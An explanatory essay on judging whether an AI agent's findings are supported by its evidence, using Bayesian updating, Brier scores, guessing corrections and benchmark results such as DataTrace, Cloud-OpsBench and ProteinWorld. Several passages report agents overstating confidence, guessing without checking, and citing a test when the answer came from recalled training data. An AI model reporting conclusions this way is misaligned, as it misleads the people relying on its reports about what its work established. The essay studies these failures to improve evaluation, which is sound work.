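# Assessing whether an AI agent's conclusions are supported by its evidence

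## What it means for a conclusion to be supported by evidence

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps, calling tools and reading their results before it answers. People use agents to search the literature, analyse data and find faults in software, and a run usually ends with a written finding. That finding can be true even if the agent's evidence doesn't support it, because the agent can reach it by guessing or by recalling the answer from training. An agent can also run a sensible test and then claim more than the result warrants.

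In an invented example, a team merges a code change, and soon afterwards the program's nightly job starts taking longer. Someone asks an agent whether the change slowed the program. The agent runs one timing test on the new version, gets a slow reading, and reports that the change caused the slowdown.

### Truth, support and confidence

A reader of that report can ask whether the change slowed the program, whether one slow reading is a good reason to think so, and whether the agent should have sounded so sure. Benchmarks often give a single mark for all three, based on whether the final answer matches an answer key, the benchmark makers' reference answer. If the change did slow the program, an agent that says so gets full marks.

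That mark can hide a lot. Kwok, Lin and Luo (2026), in *DataTrace*, a benchmark of database faults, work through an example in which two agents name the same correct culprit. A dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million where it should show $127 million, and no error appears anywhere. The cause sits several steps upstream, in a table that serves the previous day's exchange rates. One agent opens the rates and the payments and traces the path from them to the dashboard. The other reads the revenue figure and a build log, then names the rates table anyway. Across seven proprietary models available by early July 2026, average accuracy was 48%, and on average 18% of a model's correct answers came without enough inspected evidence. (The measure counts which objects an agent opened. It can't show that the agent reasoned from them.)

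Correct diagnosis and complete evidence need separate scores, because an agent can achieve either without the other. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), which covers faults in cloud systems, reports how often each happens. GPT-5 reached a correct diagnosis on incomplete evidence in 33.1% of cases on one test system and 29.4% on another, but collected all the required evidence and got the diagnosis wrong in only 3.9% and 1.5%. The much smaller Qwen3-14B showed the opposite pattern. It got the diagnosis wrong with complete evidence in 21.7% and 18.1% of cases, and right with incomplete evidence in 9.2% and 3.9%.

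In a manual audit of 100 of the "incomplete" runs from GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-27B, only 5% had found a route the benchmark's makers hadn't thought of. In 73%, the agent had stopped at a telling error message without tracing it to its source, and in 22% it had guessed while rival explanations were still open. In one run, the agent correctly blamed a wrong database port. It had seen connections fail on port 34001 but never looked up which port the database did expose, which someone would need to know to repair the fault.

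Evidence can favour a claim and still leave it doubtful, so the agent's confidence should be checked too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) sets out the standard that rational believers proportion their confidence in a hypothesis to their total evidence for it. A conclusion is therefore supported when the agent's confidence in it matches what its stated evidence and starting point warrant, whether or not the conclusion turns out to be true.

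### The update from 0.2 to 0.5

Suppose one in five of the team's past slowdowns came from the latest code change. Before any test, the probability that the change slowed the program is then 0.2. This is the prior, the probability of a claim before a given piece of evidence comes in.

Suppose the test gives a slow reading 80% of the time when the change is at fault, and 20% of the time when it isn't, because the machine happened to be busy. A slow reading is then 4 times as likely if the change is at fault as if it isn't. This factor of 4 is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. For a positive result on a test with two outcomes, it equals the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate.

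The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation. A prior of 0.2 means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Bayes' theorem in its odds form reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = 0.25 × 4 = 1

Odds of 1 mean that the posterior, the probability after the evidence, is 0.5. Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 100 slowdowns, the change causes 20, and 16 of those produce a slow reading. Of the 80 with another cause, 16 also produce a slow reading, so the change is the cause in half of the cases with a slow reading.

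Many people would mistakenly put the figure at 0.8 because the test detects 80% of the changes that cause a slowdown. This confuses the probability of the reading given the cause with the probability of the cause given the reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this base-rate fallacy to a confusion between how much a result adds and how much evidence there is in total. Here, the slow reading adds considerable support to a claim that was improbable to begin with.

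If the reading had been fast, the same numbers would have given a ratio of 1/4 and a posterior of about 0.06. A result that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change the probability. To justify a probability above 0.9, the agent would need two more slow readings of the same strength, which would take the odds from 1 to 4 to 16 and the probability to 0.94. The readings would have to be independent, though, and three runs on one busy machine are closer to one reading than to three.

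The posterior also depends on the prior. A colleague who knows that this change touched the slowest part of the program might start at 0.6, and the same reading would raise her probability to about 0.86. She and the agent can agree on how strong the test's evidence is and still disagree on the conclusion, so a report that gives a posterior without its prior is hard to check.

A real timing test can have a likelihood ratio well below 4. *EffiHolmes* (Yang, Peng and Ding, 2026) studied slowdowns that developers had reported in popular Python projects. One report was about a function in pandas, a data-analysis library, that takes about 0.002 seconds to run. At that scale, a profiler, which records where a program spends its time, could not separate the faulty step from ordinary noise. On a larger input, the faulty step's time rose sharply while the noise stayed flat. A single run on a small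 input therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and comparing a small input with a large one gives a much higher ratio.

A conclusion that claims more also needs more evidence. "This line of code is the reason" needs more than "the change slowed the program". In another pandas slowdown, the profiler showed that a sorting routine took the most time, but the fix belonged in a property further upstream that kept triggering the sort. An agent without timing data mistook that property for a fast lookup, dropped its file from the search and missed the fix. Different causes can also produce the same symptom. In *Cloud-OpsBench*, an overloaded service may point to a fault injected from outside or to a defect in the application's own code, and the agent has little basis for telling which until it reads the source code.

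Even a successful repair doesn't prove that the diagnosis was right. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) concludes that scientific agents can restore a system's behaviour without identifying what was wrong with it. If the team undoes the change and the nightly job speeds up, they have stronger evidence that the change slowed it down. But undoing the change may also have involved restarting the server, and the restart may have caused the speedup.

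### How the same report can go wrong

Suppose the agent reports 0.9 after its single slow reading. Those odds of 9 are 36 times the prior odds, so the agent has treated a ratio of 4 as if it were 36. This is over-updating, which means moving a belief further than the evidence warrants. If the agent instead reports 0.3, the odds are about 0.43 and the implied ratio is about 1.7, so it has under-updated, or moved its belief too little.

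Neither verdict depends on what actually slowed the program. Even if the change did cause the slowdown, so that 0.9 was closer to the truth than 0.5, the agent's evidence did not justify 0.9. Formal measures of updating, and scoring rules, which grade stated probabilities against outcomes, make this precise. The agent in the opening case gave no number, but its flat statement that the change caused the slowdown reads as near-certainty, so it also over-updated.

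Now suppose the agent reports 0.95 and cites the slow reading, but the figure really comes from an account of this incident that the model read in training. This is prior-knowledge leakage, in which recalled knowledge settles an answer that the agent presents, or the evaluator scores, as a finding from the gathered evidence. The figure may still be reasonable. With a likelihood ratio of 4, a posterior of 0.95 corresponds to a prior of about 0.83, and an agent that said "I recall an incident like this, so I started at 0.83" would be reporting a supported conclusion, provided the recollection warranted that prior. But the citation is wrong, because a reader who trusts it will think that one timing test can raise a claim's probability from 0.2 to 0.95, which would take a ratio of 76.

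An agent might also correctly blame the change without running any test. That is a lucky guess, a correct conclusion that the gathered evidence did not establish. An agent can still make a lucky guess after running a test. The flat report in the opening case is a lucky guess if the change was the cause, because a posterior of 0.5 does not establish that it was.

An evaluator can define and count unsupported answers without knowing the correct ones, as *Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) shows on small artificial tasks. The model sees a table with one missing value, which it could fetch with a single tool call. A separate program tries every value the gap could hold. If different values lead to different correct answers, a definite answer given without the call is unsupported, whatever the hidden value turns out to be. In 64 such cases, Qwen3-32B gave 21 unsupported answers, of which 11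 were right by luck and 10 were wrong. It was correct in 54 of the 64 cases, but its answer was supported in only 43. The split between lucky and wrong answers was nearly even partly because the design pairs each table with one hidden value that makes the model's answer right and another that makes it wrong. A Gemma 4 setup made the call in all 512 of its first responses on similar tasks and never gave an unsupported answer. These results are therefore weak evidence of how common unsupported answers are in practice.

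### Where memory and evidence enter a run

A run starts with a prompt, which contains the question and perhaps some data or background. The model writes a tool call, such as a command to time a program. The software around the model executes the call and returns an observation, in this case the measured time. The model reads the observation and either makes another call or writes its final report. The work log records the reasoning, tool calls and observations in one run.

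Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, put this into symbols for an agent that analyses a dataset *E* in answer to a question *x*. At step *i* the agent makes a call *u*ᵢ and gets back an observation *o*ᵢ, and after *n* steps it gives an answer *a*:

*o*ᵢ = Exec(*u*ᵢ, *E*)

*a* = π_θ(*x*, *τ*), where *τ* = (*u*₁, *o*₁, …, *u*ₙ, *o*ₙ)

Exec means running the call on the data, and π_θ is the agent, whose model has parameters θ, the numbers set during training. The data *E* do not appear in the second line, so they can affect the answer only through the observations. Everything the model learned in training enters through θ instead.

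Gathered evidence is what the agent observed during the task, including supplied data, tool results, and retrieved pages. Recalled knowledge is what the model learned in training. The same fact can be either, depending on how the agent got it. For example, an agent may recall an old incident from training, but if it searches for the incident and opens a page about it, that page counts as gathered evidence, and a reader can open it too.

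An agent needs recalled knowledge to interpret any evidence, so using it isn't contamination. The agent uses it to decide that a timing test is worth running and to recognize a slow reading. Unless the team supplies its own records, the agent must also get the prior of 0.2 and the ratio of 4 from it. But θ affects every step and has no entry of its own in the work log, which makes the evaluator's job difficult. A person or an LLM judge (a language model used to grade another model's answer, log or report) can easily see from the log that a test is missing. Leakage is much harder to see, because an agent that ran the test and then answered from memory may leave the same log as one that answered from the test.

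Asking an agent whether the data support its answer helps somewhat. Zhang and Li had each agent give its answer, a confidence from 0 to 100, and a separate judgement of whether the data supported the answer, so that it could at least report an answer as probably right but not supported by the data.

### When there is nothing to remember

If an agent correctly recalls an old incident, the team gets the right answer sooner, which is fine for that one question. But a change merged yesterday isn't in any training data, so an agent that has been scoring well from memory now has to rely on its tests.

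In Zhang and Li's test of 18 questions about single-cell biology, agents built on Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 averaged 95% accuracy with the data and 83% with only the question and some background. One agent got full credit for naming a gene that had been deleted from its data. For ten of the questions, the researchers replaced every gene name in the data and text with a meaningless code. Accuracy without the data fell from 87% to 27%, near chance. Accuracy with the data barely changed, so the agents could do the analysis when they had to. The codes also remove any hints in the gene names, so memory of particular findings may not explain the whole drop.

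A score of 95% on familiar questions is a poor guide to how an agent will do on unfamiliar ones unless we know how many of its answers came from the data. Zhang and Li propose also reporting evidence-grounded accuracy, the share of runs in which the agent answers correctly, responds differently when the evidence is removed, and follows the evidence when it is reversed.

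## What theory says a score can and cannot show

An evaluator learns little from one correct answer, because a careful agent and a reckless one can both give it. Asking for a probability helps, since the evaluator can then grade how sure the agent was. The usual grade is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* defines the score for a set of claims as the mean of these squares. (The original formula, from Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, adds up the squares for "rain" and "no rain", so its values are twice as large.)

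### One case and many cases

In the nightly-job example, one slow reading warrants a probability of 0.5 that the code change is at fault. An honest agent reports 0.5 and scores 0.25 whether or not the change was at fault. An agent that claims certainty scores a perfect 0 if the change was at fault and 1 if it wasn't. It looks better than the honest agent on a single case where it happens to be right, but over many such cases it averages 0.5, which is worse than the honest agent's 0.25.

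This holds in general. If the evidence warrants a probability *p* and the agent reports *q*, then

expected score = *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The term *p*(1 − *p*) reflects how uncertain the case is, and the agent can't change it. The term (*q* − *p*)² is the penalty for misstating the evidence, and it is zero only if the agent reports *p*. Brier wanted a score that gave weather forecasters no reason to report anything other than what they believed. He wrote that a forecaster who gives only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself".

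The honest agent's advantage shows reliably only over a run of cases. When the evidence in each case warrants 50% confidence and the cases are independent, an agent that always claims certainty still scores better than the honest one about 5% of the time over ten cases and about 0.6% of the time over twenty.

Even a long run leaves a gap. Take all the team's slowdowns, of which the latest change causes one in five, and compare three agents:

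| What the agent does | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Runs the timing test and updates correctly | 0.118 |
| Never looks at the test and always reports 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Runs the test and treats the result as decisive | 0.20 |

The agent that ignored its evidence scores better than the one that read too much into it. An evaluator therefore has to know what the base rate alone would score before crediting an agent with using its evidence. Brier made this comparison for his ten sample forecasts, which scored 0.19 on his doubled scale. Forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42.

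The agent that always says 0.2 is also perfectly calibrated, meaning that the claims it rates at 20% come true 20% of the time. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) explains that someone who knows nothing about the process behind the outcomes can strategically produce forecasts that pass a calibration test, however the outcomes turn out. According to *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013), when data are finite, an uninformed forecaster can pass any test that uses only forecasts and outcomes, provided an informed expert would probably pass it. These theorems assume a forecaster who sets out to beat the test, and I know of no reason to think that agents do this by default, but they do show that a good calibration record doesn't have to come from evidence.

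Many agents give no confidence score, and their wording is a poor substitute. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the language models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but hedging separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When a question left out what it referred to, the models usually picked a meaning and answered. They stated an assumption or noted the missing context in only 27 of 471 such answers.

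### Correcting for guesses

Most benchmarks mark answers right or wrong and don't require a probability. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this scoring rewards guessing over admitting uncertainty. On a four-option question, a blind guess scores a quarter of a mark on average, while a blank scores zero.

Exam designers have long had a correction for this. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*, gives it as

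corrected score = *R* − *W*/(*C* − 1)

where *R* is the number of right answers, *W* the number of wrong ones and *C* the number of options. The reasoning is that a blind guesser on four-option questions gets one right for every three wrong, so each three wrong answers point to one lucky one. An agent that answers 100 such questions and gets 60 right has a corrected score of 60 − 40/3, or about 47. On this account it knew 47 answers and guessed the other 53, of which about 13 came out right. More than a fifth of its correct answers were luck.

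The figure of 47 depends on the assumption that the agent either knows an answer or guesses blindly. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, calls that assumption "usually totally implausible". If the agent could rule out one wrong option on every question it didn't know, 60% correct would mean that it knew only 40% of the answers, and if it could rule out two, only 20%. If it held a false belief about every question it got wrong and never guessed, it knew the full 60%.

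The correction doesn't remove the effect of luck either. Frary points out that an examinee on a lucky streak does as well, relative to the others, with the correction as without it. If nobody leaves a question blank, the corrected scores rank everyone exactly as the raw scores do. When every model in a benchmark always answers, the correction therefore adds no information about which one is better.

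The correction also counts an answer as "known" whether the agent recalled it from training or worked it out from the data. It estimates how many answers were blind guesses but not which ones, and an evaluator can't tell from a single run where any particular answer came from.

### Measuring the size of a wrong update

Both methods compare an answer with the truth. To find out whether a conclusion is supported, an evaluator has to compare the agent's posterior with the one that Bayes' theorem gives for the same evidence. Chan, Charness and colleagues (2025), in *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, define the gap so that a positive number always means the belief moved too far:

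over-update = reported posterior − Bayesian posterior, if the evidence favours the claim

over-update = Bayesian posterior − reported posterior, if the evidence counts against it

They also divide the over-update by the distance the belief should have moved, from the prior to the Bayesian posterior. In the nightly-job case, the belief should rise from 0.2 to 0.5. An agent that reports 0.9 has an over-update of 0.4 and a ratio of 0.4/0.3, or about 1.3. One that reports 0.3 has an over-update of −0.2 and a ratio of about −0.7. A ratio of −1 means the agent's belief didn't change, and anything lower means it moved the wrong way. Among the 118 people in Chan and colleagues' experiment, about 27% of updates went in the wrong direction.

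Differences in probability can hide large errors near 0 and 1. If the evidence warrants 0.95 and the agent reports 0.995, the over-update is only 0.045, but the agent's odds are more than ten times too high. Working in odds avoids this. It also allows the evaluator to separate an agent's handling of the evidence from its handling of the prior, which is the purpose of a model that the economist David Grether proposed in 1980:

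log posterior odds = *c* × log likelihood ratio + *d* × log prior odds

With *c* = *d* = 1, this is Bayes' theorem. The agent underweights the evidence if *c* is below 1 and overweights it if *c* is above 1. If *d* is below 1, the agent underweights its prior, which is the base-rate fallacy, and the error is more severe the further *d* falls below 1.

### Two faults with the same symptom

Suppose an agent assigns a claim a probability of 0.9 and then sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1/3. The prior odds of 9 fall to 3, so the correct posterior is 0.75. The agent reports 0.25. Its over-update is 0.5, more than three times the 0.15 it should have moved, so it appears to have overreacted to the evidence.

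But an agent that weighs the evidence correctly and ignores its prior (*c* = 1, *d* = 0) has posterior odds of 1/3, or a probability of 0.25. An agent that uses its prior correctly but triples the weight of the evidence (*c* = 3, *d* = 1) also has odds of 9 × 1/27 = 1/3. Any pair with *c* = 1 + 2*d* gives the same report. The remedies differ, since the first agent needs to be reminded of the base rate and the second needs to read its results more cautiously.

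Giving both agents the same evidence with a prior of 0.5 distinguishes them, because the prior odds are then 1 and *d* has no effect. The agent that ignores priors reports 0.25, which is now correct, and the agent that exaggerates evidence reports about 0.04. Evidence with a ratio of 1 isolates *d* instead. From a prior of 0.9, the agent that exaggerates evidence correctly stays at 0.9, and the agent that ignores priors drops to 0.5.

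Ignoring the prior can also look like under-updating. If the evidence in the example had favoured the claim with a ratio of 3, the correct posterior would have been about 0.96. The agent with *d* = 0 would have reported 0.75, so supportive evidence would have lowered its confidence. *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) derives this effect and finds that people who neglect base rates hold beliefs that are too moderate on average, even though they can overreact to new information. In the example, the agent's over-update ratio is +3.3 for the contrary evidence and −3.3 for the supportive evidence. An evaluator who averaged the two would get zero and might conclude that the agent updates well.

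A finding that an agent over-updates or under-updates is hard to interpret without knowing the priors and ratios used in the test. The number of possible answers may matter too. Chan and colleagues cite experiments in which people updated too little when there were two possible states of the world and too much when there were more. Published results on language models also include errors in both directions. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found under-updating in every model it tested, while *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that a model gave opposing advice about twice its proper weight.

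The parameters *c* and *d* are not necessarily fixed traits of a model either. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) had language models update by Grether's rule, and the larger ones changed their inferences substantially as *c* and *d* varied. Values estimated under one prompt may therefore not hold under another.

### Whose prior counts

All these measures need a prior, and the evaluator has to decide where it comes from.

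One option is to use the agent's own prior, as Chan and colleagues did. Each of their subjects saw a grid of black and white squares for a quarter of a second, estimated the share of white ones, and then received a hint about the colour of one square. Subjects might misjudge the share after such a brief look, and the experimenters didn't want to count that as an updating error.

The weakness of this choice is that it tests only whether the agent's numbers are consistent with each other. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compared the posteriors that GPT-4o and Claude reported with those implied by their own stated priors and likelihoods, and judged both models accurate at the task. But 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite. A ratio is infinite when the model says the evidence would be impossible if the claim were false. Any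 prior above zero then leads to a posterior of 1, so a model can easily be consistent and still be badly wrong about the evidence. Tests of whether a model's beliefs drift predictably over time have the same limit.

The evaluator can instead set the prior. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) gave models a prior risk of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% for the same patient, held the clinical evidence constant, and measured how far the prediction moved for each ten-point increase. This isolates the effect of the prior. A correct reasoner's prediction would also move, so movement alone isn't an error. With a likelihood ratio of 4, for example, raising the prior from 10% to 90% should raise the posterior from 31% to 97%.

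A fixed prior works only if the agent adopts it. The colleague who starts at 0.6 makes no mistake when she reports 0.86 after a slow reading, but she seems to over-update when judged against the evaluator's prior of 0.2. After a fast reading she reports 0.27, so she seems to have raised her estimate on evidence that should have lowered it. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer (2024) note in *The Perils of Overreaction* that with two states and two possible signals, an agent whose prior differs from the evaluator's will always appear to overreact to one of the signals. An AI agent that brings recalled knowledge to the task also starts from a different prior, so it can seem to overreact even when it updates correctly.

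The third option is a prior that experts share, or a range of them. If specialists put the chance that the change was at fault between 0.1 and 0.3, a ratio of 4 gives posteriors between 0.31 and 0.63, and a report of 0.9 is unsupported under any of these priors. An evaluator who wants a single number can reasonably average the experts' priors. Chan and colleagues show that someone who is unsure which of several priors is right should, on average, reach the posterior that the average prior gives. (Their subjects instead changed their beliefs more when they were less sure of their priors.) Averaging the experts' posteriors with equal weights gives a slightly different answer, because the reading also makes some of the priors more credible than others. The bigger practical problem is that experts may already know the result under test, in which case their prior includes the evidence and the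 evaluator counts it twice.

I think a fixed prior is best for an invented task, where the agent has little to recall. For a real question, a range of expert priors is safer, with the agent's own prior reported next to it.

### Using everything one knows

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle of total evidence implies that agents shouldn't set aside what they remember, even though it would be simpler if they did. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he held that anyone who applies probability to a real situation must use all the evidence available. The statistician I. J. Good gave a reason in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). He proved that if a piece of evidence takes no resources to obtain, someone who looks at it before deciding can expect to do at least as well as someone who doesn't.

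The three agents above illustrate this. Reading the timing test correctly improves the expected score from 0.16 to 0.118. But Good's proof assumes that the person will update correctly. The agent that treats the test as decisive doesn't, and it does worse than if it had never seen the result.

For the team with the slow program, an agent that recalls a relevant incident should use it. But an evaluator who wants to know how much the timing test contributed can't learn this by scoring the final probability, because an agent that follows Carnap's principle combines the test result with everything else it knows.

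The philosopher Clark Glymour described a deeper version of this difficulty, known as the problem of old evidence, in *Theory and Evidence* (1980). Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts when Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity accounts for the extra shift. Physicists regard this as strong support for his theory. But a fact already known for certain has a probability of 1, and if P(*E*) = 1, then P(*H* | *E*) = P(*H*), so the evidence *E* can't raise the probability of the hypothesis *H*.

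This problem comes up often with language models. If an agent's training data included the incident report, including the slow reading, then its starting probability of 0.95 already reflects that reading. When it opens the same report during the task, it should stay at 0.95. An evaluator who checks only whether the probability changed would conclude that the agent ignored its evidence. If the agent multiplies its odds by 4 again, it counts the same reading twice and arrives at about 0.99.

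One reply, from Colin Howson, is to ask how much the fact would raise the hypothesis's probability for someone who didn't already know it. This works for the agent, because without the recollection the reading would raise its probability from 0.2 to 0.5. The objection is that there is often no definite answer about what someone would have believed without one piece of knowledge, since so much else would have been different. Nobody can cleanly delete one fact from a trained model either, and replacing gene names with codes, as Zhang and Li did, only approximates doing so.

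Daniel Garber replied in 1983 that physicists became more confident in relativity in 1915 because they learned that it implies the shift in Mercury's orbit. This explains the historical episode well, and an agent can also learn by working out what a known fact implies. But it doesn't explain why Mercury's orbit still supports relativity for someone who has known both the fact and the implication for years.

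Another approach, developed by David Christensen in the 1990s, separates support from change in belief. He compares the probability of the hypothesis given the fact with its probability given that the fact is false. A fact can then support a hypothesis even when nobody's confidence is rising. The comparison fails if the fact is certain, because the probability that it is false is then zero. A likelihood ratio avoids this problem if its two probabilities come from how the test works. The timing test, for example, is equally reliable whether or not anyone has seen the reading.

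### Asking for the likelihood ratio

An evaluator who cares about gathered evidence should therefore ask the agent for the likelihood ratio separately from the posterior. If the agent that remembered an incident reports its ratio of 4 along with its posterior of 0.95, a reader who doesn't trust the recollection can combine the ratio with the team's own rate of 0.2 and get a posterior of 0.5.

It is best to ask for both probabilities behind the ratio, because agents neglect how often the same result would turn up if the claim were false. An estimate of zero for that probability is a warning sign, as the infinite ratios from GPT-4o and Claude suggest.

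The ratio still depends partly on prior beliefs, because "the change is not at fault" covers several other explanations. Suppose a busy machine gives a slow reading half the time, and all other causes give one 10% of the time. If the busy machine accounts for a quarter of the alternatives, the test's false-positive rate is 20% and the ratio is 4. If it accounts for half of them, the rate is 30% and the ratio falls to about 2.7. An agent should therefore list the alternatives it considered.

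An agent that remembers the answer may work backward from it and state whatever ratio gives the right posterior. The evaluator therefore still needs to check the stated ratio against the test's known reliability, or against what the agent does when the result changes.

### Why overreaction can cost more

Over-updating and under-updating by the same amount have the same expected Brier penalty, since (*q* − *p*)² does not depend on the direction of the error. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer find that the two errors differ sharply when someone is trying to exploit the agent.

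In the model, an agent and an opponent start with the same prior. The agent privately sees a signal and updates. The opponent doesn't see the signal but knows how reliable it is and how the agent responds to each possible signal. The opponent then offers a set of bets, and the agent either takes the one that looks best given its posterior or declines them all and gets zero.

Suppose the agent reports 0.9 after a slow reading, when 0.5 is correct. The opponent offers a bet that pays the agent $1 if the change was at fault and costs it $3 if it wasn't. At 0.9 the agent expects to gain 60 cents, but at the correct 0.5 it loses $1 on average. After a fast reading the agent correctly declines the bet, so the opponent profits only after slow readings, which occur 32% of the time. The agent therefore loses an average of 32 cents per run, and the opponent can make that loss as large as it likes by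 multiplying the stakes.

An agent that under-reacts to every signal can't lose on average in this way. Suppose it reports 0.3 after a slow reading and 0.1 after a fast one, when the correct probabilities are 0.5 and 0.06. It will accept a bet that pays $10 if the change was at fault and costs $1 otherwise, whichever reading it gets. On average, the bet loses about 35 cents after a fast reading and gains $4.50 after a slow one, for an overall gain of $1.20 per run. Because an under-reacting agent stays too close to its prior, any bad bet it accepts after one signal is good enough after others to make up for the loss.

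The result depends on strong assumptions: the opponent knows the agent's updating rule, the agent accepts bets of any size, and both share a prior. If the agent can see more than two signals, the proof that any overreaction is exploitable also requires the possible correct posteriors to be suitably independent, so that none is a mixture of the others. Real agents usually have spending limits, and few adversaries know exactly how an agent will respond to a given result. The theorem is a reason to worry more about overclaiming when the stakes are high and other parties can choose what to offer the agent.

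In this model, an agent that under-reacts to evidence cannot be exploited, which means only that it does no worse on average than by declining every bet. It may still miss many good bets. An agent that runs a test and leaves its prior unchanged counts as under-reacting, so no opponent can exploit it, even though the evidence had no effect on its conclusion. The result is therefore not a reason to prefer agents that barely update.

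## Tests where the correct belief can be computed

An evaluator needs the correct posterior to measure how far an agent over-updated, but in most real investigations nobody knows it. The evaluator can instead invent a task, listing the possible hypotheses and choosing a prior for each one and the probability of every observation under it. The agent sees some observations and reports its new probabilities. The evaluator then uses Bayes' theorem to compute the exact posterior for the same observations and measures how far the agent's answer is from it.

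### Measuring the distance between beliefs

The question about the nightly job has two possible answers, so one subtraction shows how far off the agent is. A task with eight hypotheses needs a measure that compares all eight probabilities at once. Total variation distance (TVD) adds up the absolute differences between the correct probabilities *p* and the reported probabilities *q*, then halves the sum:

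TVD(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σ |*p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*)|

It runs from 0 to 1 and equals the amount of probability the agent would have to move to get the right answer. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence uses ratios instead of differences:

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*x*) ln(*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*))

It is also 0 when the two beliefs are identical, but it has no upper limit. After one slow reading, the correct probability that the code change is at fault is 0.5. The two measures grade possible reports as follows:

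| Reported probability | TVD | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 1.61 |
| 1 | 0.50 | infinite |

As the reported probability rises from 0.99 to 1, the TVD barely changes, but the KL divergence becomes infinite. An agent that reports 1 has ruled out an explanation that has a probability of 0.5. No later evidence can raise that explanation's probability above zero, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero.

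Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, chose KL divergence for this reason. They think that discarding a hypothesis that is still plausible does more harm in science than keeping one too long after the evidence has ruled it out. To keep the scores finite, they raised every reported probability to at least one in a million. With this floor, a report of certainty in the example scores 6.2. A floor of one in a billion would have given 9.7, so a very large KL score partly reflects the choice of floor. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, used TVD to avoid this problem.

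Neither measure shows the direction of an error. A report of 0.1 is exactly as far from 0.5 as a report of 0.9.

### Are the numbers probabilities at all?

Before comparing models with the correct posterior, Filbry and colleagues checked whether the models' numbers obeyed the basic rules of probability. They used Dutch books, sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. Someone who gives an event a 60% chance and its opposite a 50% chance should be willing to pay $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and $0.50 for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. The two tickets together cost $1.10 and always pay $1.

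The researchers took questions about future events from ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark, and built ten scenarios for each of three rules. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1. A narrow event can't be more probable than a broader one that includes it. Two wordings of the same question must get the same answer.

When Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemma-4-31B-it and Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct answered each question in a separate chat, almost every combination of model and rule had violations in more than half of the scenarios. Gemini gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55% chance that someone else would. It gave Russia a 60% chance of controlling at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026, but an 80% chance of controlling at least 75%.

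Violations fell sharply when a model answered the related questions in one chat. Gemini broke a rule in three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma in one. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but don't keep a consistent set of beliefs across separate chats.

Some of the contradictions between chats may be noise. The researchers sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7, which lets a model's answer vary from call to call, and they counted any mismatch as a violation, however small. A useful baseline would be how often a model's answers differ when it gets the identical question twice. The good results within a chat are also easier to achieve than they look, because the earlier answer is already in the chat and the model only has to subtract it from 100%. Still, the within-chat results justify treating the numbers a model gives in one chat as probabilities, and the researchers'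 other tests rely on this.

### Identifying invented proteins

In ProteinWorld, the researchers' main test, the agent has to identify a protein from laboratory measurements. A program generates each world with made-up proteins, attributes and experiments, so the agent can't answer from memory. The prompt contains the prior, the distribution of every attribute for every protein, how each experiment works, and the results so far.

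In a small example, an unknown protein is one of four candidates with equal prior probabilities. An experiment called ProtFold-X Analysis measures its "Helix-Torsion Index" as −1.47. For the protein Xylocorein, this index follows a bell curve centred on −0.78, and the reading is about one standard deviation from the centre. The reading is 2.7 standard deviations from the centre for Nebulase and more than five for the other two proteins. It is therefore about 29 times as likely for Xylocorein as for Nebulase, and the correct posterior is 0.967 for Xylocorein, 0.033 for Nebulase and practically zero for the rest.

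Gemma-4-31B-it first answered with reasoning switched off, so it could not write out intermediate steps. It assigned a probability of 0.643 to Xylocorein and 0.357 to Nebulase. It correctly ranked Xylocorein first and ruled out the other two proteins, but it treated a likelihood ratio of 29 as if it were 1.8. With reasoning switched on, it calculated the probability density of the reading for each protein and got the exact posterior.

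The full test used five worlds, each with eight proteins and six experiments. Every protein was the right answer once, for a total of 40 runs. Filbry and colleagues compared each model with an ideal Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments. The model and the agent each picked the experiment that looked most informative given their current beliefs, so a model with bad beliefs also collected less useful evidence.

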